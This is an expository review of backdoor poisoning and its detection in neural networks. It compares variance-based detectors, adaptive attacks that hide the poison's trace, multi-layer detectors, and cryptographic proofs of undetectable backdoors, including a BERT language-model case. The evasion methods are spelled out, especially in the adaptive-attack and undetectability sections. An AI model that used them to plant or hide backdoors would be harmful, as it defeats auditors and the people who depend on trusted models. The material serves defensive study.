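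These limits vary between experiments. With 250 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in every run. Hayase and colleagues used the same number with a different trigger and pair of labels, and their attack still succeeded 88.0% of the time after filtering. When Hayase and colleagues used a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the plain method failed even with 500 poisoned images. The backdoor worked on 97.5% of triggered inputs before filtering and 97.6% after.

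Their explanation is that the trace of the poison "commonly hides in such low-variance directions". They support this in three ways. One is a pair of plots of the same activations. Clean and poisoned images are indistinguishable on the top two principal components. They can be told apart on the two-dimensional plane that best separates them, but the activations vary much less there than on the top two components.

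Hayase and colleagues also trained networks on poisoned data containing several variants of a trigger instead of one. This spreads the trace over several lower components. The plain method checks only one, so the test is partly aimed at it. With 500 poisoned images and a single variant, the plain method cut the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With two variants it cut the rate only from 98.7% to 91.4%, and with three only from 99.0% to 97.0%. Activation clustering left rates of 82% or more in all three cases, even though the researchers specified which of its two clusters to delete from. SPECTRE brought the rate down to 0.2% or less in all nine pixel tests.

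The best evidence comes from comparing three versions of SPECTRE. The table shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE removes without whitening, with whitening by the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data, and with whitening by a robust estimate of the clean covariance.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, one variant | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
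| | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Pixel, three variants | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Wave, one variant | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

Whitening only rescales directions, so if it takes the number removed from 0 to 124 out of 125, the poison must have been in directions where clean images vary relatively little. Ordinary whitening also recovers more than the theory's worst case would suggest. A likely reason is the way SPECTRE scores examples. If $\tilde a_i$ is a whitened activation and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened activations, the score is

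$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde a_i^\top Q\,\tilde a_i}{\operatorname{tr} Q}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared length of the activation, up to a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends increasingly on the directions with the most variance left after whitening, until only the top component counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which falls between these extremes. Ordinary whitening hides the direction of the poison, but the poisoned activations can still be unusually long, and the score partly reflects that length. In one test with 500 poisoned images and robust whitening, scoring by the top component alone missed 118 of them, scoring by length missed 3, and scoring with $\alpha = 4$ missed none.

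In these experiments, a "low-variance" direction may still be among the top hundred or so of 4,096. SPECTRE kept at most about a hundred principal components of the activations, so the poison it caught had to show up in those. The results therefore show that poison often misses the top component, but not that it reaches the thousands of directions below the first hundred.

The number of components also has to suit the attack, a tradeoff the theory predicts. For one attack that used subtly altered images with correct labels, SPECTRE worked only with 55 components or fewer, because the clean data were too irregular in the lower components for a robust estimate. For a two-variant pixel trigger with 31 poisoned images, it needed at least 85 components. Across all the attacks, always using 20 components removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, while always using 100 removed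 86.8% on average and 4.0% in the worst case.

Hayase and colleagues get around this by trying many values. For each value, they delete the suspected images, whiten all the data with the covariance of the remaining images, and compute the mean score. If the deleted images were the poison, the remaining ones give a good estimate of the clean covariance, so the poison stands out and the mean score is high. Using the value with the highest mean score removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Applying the same method to every label identified the attacker's label in every case where the backdoor worked on more than a third of triggered inputs.

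### Four detectors on six attacks

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran all four detectors on the same attacks, again on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images. BadNet stamps a small patch on the image, and Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image. ISSBA and Dynamic use a different trigger for each image. The clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, and TaCT's backdoor works only on images from a chosen class. The table shows the *elimination rate*, the share of poisoned examples that the detector removed, averaged over three runs.

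| | BadNet | Blend | ISSBA | Dynamic | Clean-label | TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 87.8% | 94.4% | 62.9% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 100% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Every detector handles BadNet, the attack on which researchers most often test defences, and SPECTRE handles everything. After SPECTRE's filtering and retraining, no backdoor worked on more than 7.7% of triggered inputs. (Qi and colleagues also built two attacks to evade these detectors, and those did much better.)

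For three of the attacks, activation clustering removed about a third of the poison on average across three runs, but the attack success rates after retraining suggest that it caught nearly all of the poison in one run and none in the other two.

A high elimination rate does not guarantee safety. Spectral signatures removed 87.8% of the Dynamic poison, leaving about 18 images, and the retrained model still had an attack success rate of 72.4%. For ISSBA, they removed only 63.5%, leaving about 55 images, yet the attack success rate dropped to 1.1%. An attack survives if enough poisoned images remain for the network to learn the trigger, and the number needed varies a lot between attacks.

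The detectors also differed in their false alarms. The spectral signatures method, which deletes a fixed number of images per label, deleted about 4% of the clean images, while SPECTRE deleted 0.2%.

### Where the detectors do worse

Liu and colleagues got much less consistent results from SPECTRE. They planted backdoors in training sets made by *dataset distillation*, which compresses a large set into a few synthetic images, for example reducing CIFAR-10's 50,000 to 100. They then used SPECTRE to pick out the poisoned images under the attacker's label. Its accuracy ranged from 20% to 100% over 16 combinations of data, network and distillation method. Half of the images under that label were poisoned, so guessing would give 50%, and SPECTRE did no better in 8 of the 16 cases. The other detectors also failed. SCAn never reached its threshold, and the plain spectral score was on average lower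 for poisoned images than for clean ones in 11 cases.

This was a harsh test for SPECTRE, which is designed to detect a minority in the data. The test data had no minority, and a handful of images is too few to estimate a covariance well. The results suggest that SPECTRE is unreliable on very small or heavily poisoned datasets, but they are weak evidence of how it performs on thousands of images with a few per cent of them poisoned.

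In *SoK*, a much larger comparison, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and ran about 3,000 experiments of their own. Over 73% of the defences had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In these experiments, filtering with spectral signatures at default settings often preserved the model's accuracy but left the backdoor active. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the average attack success rate after filtering was 41.4% when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%.

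The small number of images per label in CIFAR-100 may explain why this result differs from the earlier finding that more poison is easier to detect. Each label has only 500 clean training images. If all the poison carries one label, then poison equal to 1% of the dataset matches that label's clean images in number, and at 5% it outnumbers them five to one. The lemma of Tran and colleagues requires the poison to be a minority, and once it isn't, the clean images may look like the outliers. An attacker who can add that much poison can therefore evade the detector without using low-variance directions, though a user who counted the images per label would notice.

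Newer attacks also form less distinct clusters. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, the activations and the weights. For activations they used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when clean and poisoned examples form two tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets scored 0.355 and Blend 0.276. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, scored −0.007, though its backdoor worked on 98.9% of triggered images. They computed the score on a flattened map of the activations, which can distort distances. The Narcissus poison did differ from clean data on another measure, which compares the two groups along the directions that best separate them. It scored 1.90, against 2.54 for BadNets.

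*Checkerboard* (2026) reports detector scores for another clean-label attack. Spectral signatures caught none of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images but flagged 15% of the clean ones, and SCAn's statistic was 0.48, far below its threshold of 7.39. According to the paper, the detectors failed because the faint trigger doesn't create a distinct enough group in the activations.

The trace may also weaken without any deliberate effort. *WaNet* (2021) describes an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. It reports that the top component did not separate 1,172 poisoned examples from 5,000 clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned images split into subgroups according to what they originally showed. These subgroups could spread the trace over several components, much as multiple trigger variants did in Hayase and colleagues' tests.

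Tajalli and colleagues also tested ten defences, including SPECTRE and spectral signatures, and found that their success depended on the attack. Detectors that use activations did best against attacks that leave a large trace in the activations. A detector's results on BadNets are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect an attack whose trace is mainly in the weights.

All four detectors need the training set, including the poisoned examples. The results therefore apply to a company that filters images from untrusted sources before training a classifier, but not to someone who downloads a finished model.

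## Experiments: attackers who know the detector

The detectors described so far look for a trace that most backdoors leave by accident. Qi and colleagues give two explanations for this trace. The first, which Tran and colleagues proposed, is that the network amplifies the trigger. The second is that the backdoor amounts to a separate task. The network can fit the poisoned images using the trigger alone, so nothing in training requires it to represent them like the clean images with the same label.

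Neither effect is necessary for a backdoor to work. The last step of an image classifier is a linear function of the activation just before it, so if an image of a truck with the trigger produced exactly the same activation as some real image of a bird, the network would label it "bird", and no statistic of that layer could distinguish the two. An attacker might therefore be able to suppress the trace at any one late layer. But the pixels still show a truck, so somewhere between the first layer and the last, the image's activations have to change from resembling those of trucks to resembling those of birds.

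An *adaptive attack* is designed by someone who knows which detector or defence the auditor will use. Its success depends partly on whether the attacker controls the training or only contributes some of the data.

### Attackers who control the training

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, assumed an attacker who trains the network. They made poisoned and clean activations at a late layer hard to tell apart, then tested the result with spectral signatures and activation clustering. The table gives the range over four combinations of two network designs and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic sign images. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the two clusters match the true groups, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance.

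| | Ordinary backdoor | Adaptive backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Poison left by spectral signatures | 0.6–2.4% | 46.9–68.5% |
| Attack success after retraining | 0–1.5% | 89.9–97.3% |
| Adjusted Rand index of the clusters | 0.979–0.998 | 0.0006–0.642 |
| Attack success after deleting a cluster and retraining | 0–1.9% | 74.3–96.2% |

The conditions favoured the detectors. Poison made up 31% or 46% of the images under the target label, and a gap adds more variance when the poisoned share is larger. For activation clustering, Tan and Shokri also deleted whichever cluster contained more poison, whereas a real auditor would have had to work out which cluster that was. On the traffic signs, spectral signatures did worse than chance. The method deleted about 69% of the images under the target label but only 32% of the poison in one network and 46% in the other, so clean images must have tended to score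 higher than poisoned ones.

Tan and Shokri also tested pruning, which deletes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered inputs. Pruning could still remove the adaptive backdoor completely from a CIFAR-10 network, but only by cutting the network's accuracy to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

These results depend on the auditor using the attacker's network to compute the activations. Both filters need the poisoned training set, so the auditor could train a fresh network on it. Because the concealment is in the attacker's weights rather than the images, a fresh network would probably show the ordinary trace. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a related experiment. An attacker trained a model so that poisoned features resembled clean ones, and the backdoor worked on 80.84% of triggered images. When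 the defender trained the model instead, using the paper's own defence, the success rate fell to 1.90% and accuracy on clean images rose from 75.58% to 90.03%. The paper's explanation is that the concealment doesn't carry over to a model trained without the attacker's objective, though the defence itself presumably helped too.

Controlling training therefore helps an attacker most against people who download a finished model, who usually can't run these two filters. Such an attacker could also edit the weights directly.

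### Attackers who only contribute data

Qi and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who controls only a few training examples. The victim trains the network, so any concealment has to come from those examples. Their two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, each use 150 mislabelled images. Adaptive-Blend is compared with an ordinary attack called Blend, and Adaptive-Patch with an ordinary attack that uses the same patches without the full concealment. The table shows elimination rates on CIFAR-10.

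| | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Ordinary patches | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 0% |

SPECTRE removed almost none of the poison here, though it had removed nearly all of it in every ordinary attack on this dataset. After its filtering and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still worked on 69.0% of triggered images and Adaptive-Patch on 94.8%, compared with 5.7% for Blend. The zeros for activation clustering are weaker evidence that the adaptive attacks evade detection, because it missed the ordinary versions too. Spectral signatures still removed two or three times as much poison as deleting the same number of images at random, which would have removed about 4%.

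The silhouette score of the activations was 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch. The six ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47.

Concealment weakened the Blend attack much more than the patch attack. Without any defence, Blend worked on 89.0% of triggered images and Adaptive-Blend on only 76.5%. Strengthening the concealment further brought SPECTRE's elimination rate to zero, but the attack success rate eventually fell to 56.5%. Adaptive-Patch had a success rate of 97.5%, compared with 100% for the ordinary patches.

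The attacker also has to poison neither too few images nor too many. With 50 images, Adaptive-Blend worked only 18.1% of the time. As the number approached 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues explain that with so many examples the network learns a strong response to the trigger despite the concealment. The theory of whitened audits suggests a second reason. In the 64-dimensional layer they examined, with 150 poisoned images among a label's 5,000 clean ones, an auditor who knew the clean covariance could find the poisoned direction if the gap exceeded about 2 clean standard deviations. With 1,000 poisoned images, a gap of about 0.9 would be enough.

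Poisoning only a few images isn't enough by itself to hide them, though. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary Blend attack to 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them.

### Shrinking the trace or moving it

An attacker can escape a variance-based audit in two ways. The first is to *relocate* the trace to a low-variance direction, where the top principal component doesn't capture it but whitening exposes it. The second is to *shrink* the trace until the gap between poisoned and clean activations is small even when measured in clean standard deviations, so whitening doesn't expose it.

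Scattering the poison is an intermediate case. In the running example, the poison adds about 1.05 to the whitened variance in one direction. If the attacker splits the same poison into ten equal groups and shifts them in ten perpendicular directions, each direction gains only about 0.11, roughly the detection threshold for 64 dimensions and 5,000 examples. But every poisoned example is still six standard deviations from the centre. An auditor who scored examples by their whitened length would catch most of them in 64 dimensions, though in 4,096 dimensions the ordinary variation in length would hide them.

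The attacks of Qi and colleagues seem to combine scattering with shrinking, and they tested the two parts separately on Adaptive-Blend:

| | Attack success without defence | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly scattering | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| Mainly weakening the response to the trigger | 52.1% | 28.0% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% |

Scattering alone left most of the poison detectable by a whitened audit, as expected from the arithmetic. Weakening the response hid more of the poison but badly damaged the backdoor.

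The low silhouette scores don't show whether the trace shrank or moved. They use ordinary distances, so a group that had moved to a low-variance direction would also seem to overlap with the clean examples. A better test is to use the true labels to fit the linear boundary that best separates the two groups. If the trace had only moved, this boundary should still separate them well. Qi and colleagues found that the groups were much closer together, measured relative to this boundary, than in ordinary attacks, which suggests that the trace shrank.

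They also found that some difference remained, and left open whether an attacker who only contributes data can remove it entirely. Some of the remaining difference may be due to chance. In 64 dimensions, a boundary fitted to 150 examples of one group and 5,000 of the other would typically show a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation even if both groups had the same distribution.

SPECTRE's removal rates of zero are weaker evidence that the poison's trace shrank than they look. In these tests, SPECTRE deleted images only from the label it found most suspicious. Deleting 225 images at random from the correct label would have removed six or seven poisoned ones, so an average of zero suggests that SPECTRE picked the wrong label. In VGG-16, another image classifier, the plain spectral method removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, while SPECTRE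 removed none. Part of the trace in that model was in the top component, where it is easiest to find. On the traffic signs, SPECTRE also missed three of the four ordinary attacks, so its failure on the adaptive ones is little evidence that they were well hidden.

In these experiments, an attacker can make the trace at one late layer much smaller, though this usually weakens the backdoor somewhat, and SPECTRE sometimes misses what is left. This isn't enough to conclude that changes hidden in low-variance directions reliably escape detection.

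### Looking at more than one layer

An attacker who hides the trace at one late layer may still leave it at others. The detector in *FLARE* (2024) combines abnormal values from every hidden layer, then searches for a subspace in which the clean examples form a compact cluster and divides the whole dataset in two. The search helps against attacks that include correctly labelled images with a similar trigger. In a test on one such attack, it reduced the share of clean images wrongly flagged from 20.15% to zero. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught over 95% of the poisoned examples in 21 of 22 ordinary attacks.

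Against Adaptive-Patch, FLARE caught 92.10% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean ones. But 10% of the training set (5,000 images) was poisoned in this test, far beyond the point at which Qi and colleagues found that the concealment weakens. FLARE also missed nearly 400 poisoned images, and 150 were enough to plant the backdoor in the original experiments. The FLARE paper gives no attack success rate after filtering for this test, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would have survived.

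*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test because it follows Qi and colleagues' implementation of the attacks. Its detector examines inputs while the model is in use. At each layer, it ranks all reference examples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the model's predicted class. An image of a real bird should be close to other birds at most layers, whereas a truck with the trigger starts out close to other trucks and has to move further to get close to the birds. The detector gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well, and it compares each input only with clean examples of its predicted class.

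The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered inputs a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| | Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend, traffic signs | Adaptive-Patch, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | none caught | none caught | 1.9% | 50.8% |
| TED, the earlier version | 69.4% | 79.3% | 95.4% | 60.1% |
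| TED-LaST | 93.7% | 92.9% | 96.7% | 98.0% |

This is good evidence that the attacks leave a trace elsewhere in the network. However, TED-LaST needs 200 clean examples per class, and half of the inputs in the test carried a trigger. The published figures for Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 imply that TED-LaST caught about 93% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged about 6% of clean ones. At those rates, if one input in a hundred carried a trigger, about six out of seven alarms would be false. Detecting triggered inputs while the model is in use may also be easier than finding the training examples that planted the backdoor.

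*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores to detect triggered inputs to language models. The first is the whitened distance between an input's activations and those of clean examples, at the three layers that best separate the classes. The second measures how much a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer. The method then retrains the model to unlearn its behaviour on the flagged inputs. Hu and colleagues tested it on BERT, a small language model, against four attacks that pulled poisoned activations towards clean ones. After the retraining, these attacks worked on 0% to 12.28% of triggered inputs, compared with 0.22% to 5.81% for the ordinary versions. The researchers didn't publish detection rates for these tests, and the retraining may work even if the detector misses many triggered inputs.

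### Detectors that use other evidence

Some detectors, such as STRIP, don't require poisoned and clean activations to be separable. STRIP mixes a suspect input with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. Qi and colleagues found that, at a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 99.9% of inputs with the Adaptive-Patch trigger but only 7.4% of those with the Adaptive-Blend trigger. In Mo and colleagues' tests, it caught only about 1% of the Adaptive-Patch inputs. The choice of trigger may explain part of the difference. When Qi and colleagues used a fainter trigger, STRIP's detection rate fell to 35.0%, though the backdoor then worked only 59.7% of the time.

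Defenders can also check the training data with a model the attacker has never touched. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to look for images whose labels don't fit. An attacker can't hide from this by changing the suspect network's activations. In a test with a trigger adapted as in Adaptive-Blend, the method caught most strongly triggered images but missed many weakly triggered ones. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, again far more than Qi and colleagues did. An attack that leaves the labels correct would presumably be harder to catch this way.

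*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) presents a method meant to separate the trigger's effect from the features that normally identify the target class. It reports that the method worked well against Adaptive-Blend and against a variant designed to defeat the method by mixing features of the target class into the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every such detector has to assume something about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set without changing any labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to answer "cat". The data alone doesn't show that the hats are malicious, since a real collection of photographs could contain the same pattern by accident.

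They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with some feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, the effect of adding one more. A backdoor that works after only a few poisoned examples must raise $g$ quickly, so this assumption depends on the attack's success rather than on the shape of its activations. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, an attacker could have used that feature as a better trigger. But an attacker who accepts a less reliable backdoor, as in Adaptive-Blend, may be able to keep the trigger weaker than some natural feature, and the detector would then flag the wrong examples.

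## Proofs that some changes cannot be found

When a detector misses a backdoor in an experiment, a better detector might still find it, but a proof of undetectability rules out every detector of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented. Cryptographers have produced several such proofs since 2022. The proofs apply to particular types of network and depend on what the auditor can see and how long they can compute.

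### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays a company to train a classifier. An honest company runs the agreed training algorithm, but a dishonest one runs a different algorithm that produces a classifier and a secret key. The company can use the key to flip the classifier's answer by making a small change to an input. The backdoor is undetectable if no permitted test can tell the dishonest company's classifiers from the honest company's.

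Let $h$ be an honest classifier, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $A$ a test that outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored. The *advantage* of the test is

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| ,$$

which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that guesses.

*Black-box undetectability* concerns tests that can only send inputs to the classifier and read its answers. *White-box undetectability* concerns tests that see every weight.

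Undetectability can be computational or statistical. Two populations of models are *computationally indistinguishable* if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the problem size $n$ grows. They are *statistically close* if even a test with unlimited time has a small advantage. The largest advantage any test can have is the *total variation distance* between the two populations, $\tfrac12\int|\rho_1-\rho_0|$, where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are their probability densities. If the guarantee is only computational, the weights may contain a trace of the backdoor that an auditor with enough time could find.

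Black-box undetectability is fairly easy to achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of cryptography already depends on this assumption. Even an auditor who reads the weights cannot find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree, but that auditor may notice the extra components the backdoor needs inside the network. An audit based on variance requires access to the weights or activations, so only the white-box results apply to it.

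### A hidden direction with raised variance

One white-box result concerns a very simple network with a single hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Neuron $i$ has a weight vector $g_i$ of $d$ numbers, which the honest company draws at random and never trains. The dishonest company draws the vectors from a slightly different distribution. The auditor therefore faces a hypothesis test:

$$H_0:\; g_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\, I) \qquad\text{or}\qquad H_1:\; g_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\, I+\theta\,\nu\nu^\top),$$

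where $\nu$ is a secret unit vector with only a few nonzero entries. The company tampers with nothing except its random numbers. The client can choose the training data and the algorithm, and may even see the random numbers afterwards, and the proof still holds. An auditor who has the weights and the data can compute any activation, so the proof covers audits of activations as well as audits of weights. Goldwasser and colleagues name spectral signatures and SPECTRE among the methods that must fail.

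The backdoor lies along $\nu$, where the weights have variance $1+\theta$, compared with 1 in every other direction. It stays hidden because the increase is small and the auditor does not know which entries of $\nu$ are nonzero.

Suppose a layer had a million weight vectors in a million dimensions, with $\theta = 0.5$ and 1,000 nonzero entries of equal size in $\nu$. Real layers are much smaller, but large numbers make the effect clear. By the threshold for ordinary PCA, the top principal component responds only to an added variance above $\sqrt{d/m} = 1$, so it does not reveal the spike. Checking one coordinate at a time does not help either, because the spike raises the variance of each affected coordinate by only 0.0005, from 1 to 1.0005, while the sampling error of each estimate is about 0.0014.

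If the auditor knew which 1,000 coordinates to examine, the threshold would drop to $\sqrt{1{,}000/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.03$, and the spike would be obvious. An auditor with unlimited time could detect the spike by trying every set of 1,000 coordinates, since no set would show nearly as much extra variance by chance. But there are about $10^{3432}$ sets. Deciding whether such a spike exists is called *sparse PCA detection*, and nobody knows an efficient method for it in this range.

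The evidence that no efficient method exists comes from another problem, *planted clique*. If each pair among a million people is friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends will have fewer than 40 members. Suppose someone then makes 200 of these people all friends with one another. This planted group is unmistakable once found, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds planted groups much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000. Statisticians have proved that an efficient method for sparse PCA detection in the hard range would also solve planted clique, so Goldwasser and colleagues can base their guarantee on the belief that planted clique is hard.

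The guarantee holds only for certain parameter values. Goldwasser and colleagues allow up to about $\sqrt d$ nonzero entries and a $\theta$ below some constant. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact condition, requiring $\theta$ to be well below $k\sqrt{\log d/m}$, where $k$ is the number of nonzero entries. A direction with too few nonzero entries can therefore be detected. With only 10 nonzero entries in the example, each affected coordinate would have a variance of 1.05, about 35 standard errors above normal, and an auditor could find them by listing the coordinates with the most variance.

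A weak spike also requires a strong trigger. The company activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of $\nu$ to the input. For inputs of length 1, the proof requires this addition to be longer than $1/\theta$, which in the example is more than twice the length of the input. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract the two to get $\nu$. An auditor who knows $\nu$ can measure the variance of the weights along it directly. Goldwasser and colleagues present the network as a proof of concept and did not try to optimise it.

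### Hidden directions with ordinary variance, or almost none

The other white-box result by Goldwasser and colleagues concerns *random Fourier features*, an older machine learning method that applies a cosine to random projections of the input. The backdoor makes the random numbers bunch up at regular intervals along the secret direction, like a stack of thin pancakes, instead of forming a smooth bell curve. The intervals are so small that the variance is almost the same as in a model without the backdoor, so an audit of the covariance fails.

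The proof assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. However, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the key to this backdoor gives its holder little advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs without it.

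Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for deeper networks, and their hidden direction has almost *no* variance. Three conditions apply:

- The first layer is an $m\times n$ matrix of random Gaussian weights that training never changes, with many fewer neurons ($m$) than inputs ($n$).
- The later layers, which training can adjust, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

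Their backdoor is also of a different kind. Its owner knows a vector $z$, with entries of $+1$ and $-1$, that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. The owner can therefore make the network give nearly the same output for two different inputs. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's output for an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the output for the original than to that for another random ankle boot.

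For this to work, every weight vector in the first layer must be almost perpendicular to $z$, so the weights hardly vary along it. This does not make $z$ stand out, because the auditor sees only $m$ weight vectors in $n$ dimensions. If $m = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, even an honest network has at least 9,900 perpendicular directions along which the weights do not vary at all. The only unusual thing about $z$ is that all its entries are $+1$ or $-1$. Honest networks almost always have such vectors too, but nobody knows what they are, whereas the dishonest trainer knows $z$ because they chose it before choosing the weights.

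The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A simple test that sums all the squared weights comes close to this limit. Each backdoored weight vector lacks roughly one unit of squared length, so the sum falls from about $mn$ to about $mn - m$, while its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2mn}$. In the example, the sum drops by 100 from a million, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. An auditor who uses this test on an equal mix of honest and backdoored networks would be right about 51% of the time, and more computing power would not help much.

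This requires no assumption that a problem is hard. Bogdanov and colleagues use one only to show that outsiders cannot find such pairs of inputs themselves, and there they assume that *learning with errors*, another problem related to lattices, is hard.

Between them, these three constructions hide directions with raised, ordinary and almost zero variance. A change can be hidden in a low-variance direction, but the proofs do not require low variance. The change is hidden if the changed model looks the same as honest models, or as models that no efficient test can tell from honest ones.

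### Ordinary image classifiers

Nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights, as they can for a random layer, so Choudhary and colleagues construct their own reference. They take a trained image classifier and add Gaussian noise to the weight vectors of some neurons in its final, fully connected layers. They prove that, if the noise is small enough and the classifier is rarely close to undecided, the noisy model almost always gives the same answers as the original and is therefore as clean. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a sparse spike, so telling it from the noisy reference is again the sparse PCA detection problem. Here $\theta$ is the variance of the spike divided by the variance of the noise.

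The guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one. The advantage of any efficient test tends to zero as the layers get wider, but it may do so slowly, and the theorem gives no figure for any particular width.

On three types of network and three sets of images, the researchers tested three detectors that work by reconstructing a trigger. In every setting, they ran each detector on ten backdoored models and ten noisy references. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. Because each setting had so few models and the researchers count a difference in either direction as an advantage, a detector that flagged a third of the models at random would score about 0.16. None of the detectors measures the variance of the weights, so these tests provide little evidence about how well variance-based audits would do.

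A much simpler test seems to work on some of the same models. This table gives the accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, averaged over ten runs:

| | Original | Noisy reference | Backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

For ResNet-18, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.6 percentage points for the references and 4.3 for the backdoored models. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could tell most of the backdoored models from the references by checking whether accuracy was above 85%. The gap for ResNet-18 was similar on the other two sets of images. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and Choudhary and colleagues allow the auditor to have suitable data. These models were therefore detectable,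 which doesn't contradict the theorem because it describes ever wider layers. The vision transformers are better evidence for the attack because they lost little accuracy.

The spikes may also have been too strong for the theorem to apply. The researchers report that $\theta$ grew no faster than $k$. But the number of altered neurons in a layer is proportional to $k$, so for layers of equal width the theorem requires $\theta$ to stay well below roughly $\sqrt{k\log d}$, a much stricter limit.

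*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects to the noisy reference because training would not naturally produce its weights. The theorem implies that a detector that flags the backdoored models must also flag the noisy references. But if honest developers never publish models with such noise, a platform could reject both kinds without inconveniencing them. Choudhary and colleagues would reply that a sound detector must not flag a model that behaves exactly like a clean one. That is a reasonable way to define a backdoor detector, but an auditor may instead want to know whether anybody has tampered with the weights.

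Any network that has learned to tell deer from horses has a direction in its activations that separates the two. Eggen and colleagues strengthen the network's response along a sparse version of such a direction, instead of a random one. An auditor who finds extra variance there can't be sure whether the network simply learned it. Even without tampering, trained weights have variances beyond the range that chance would produce.

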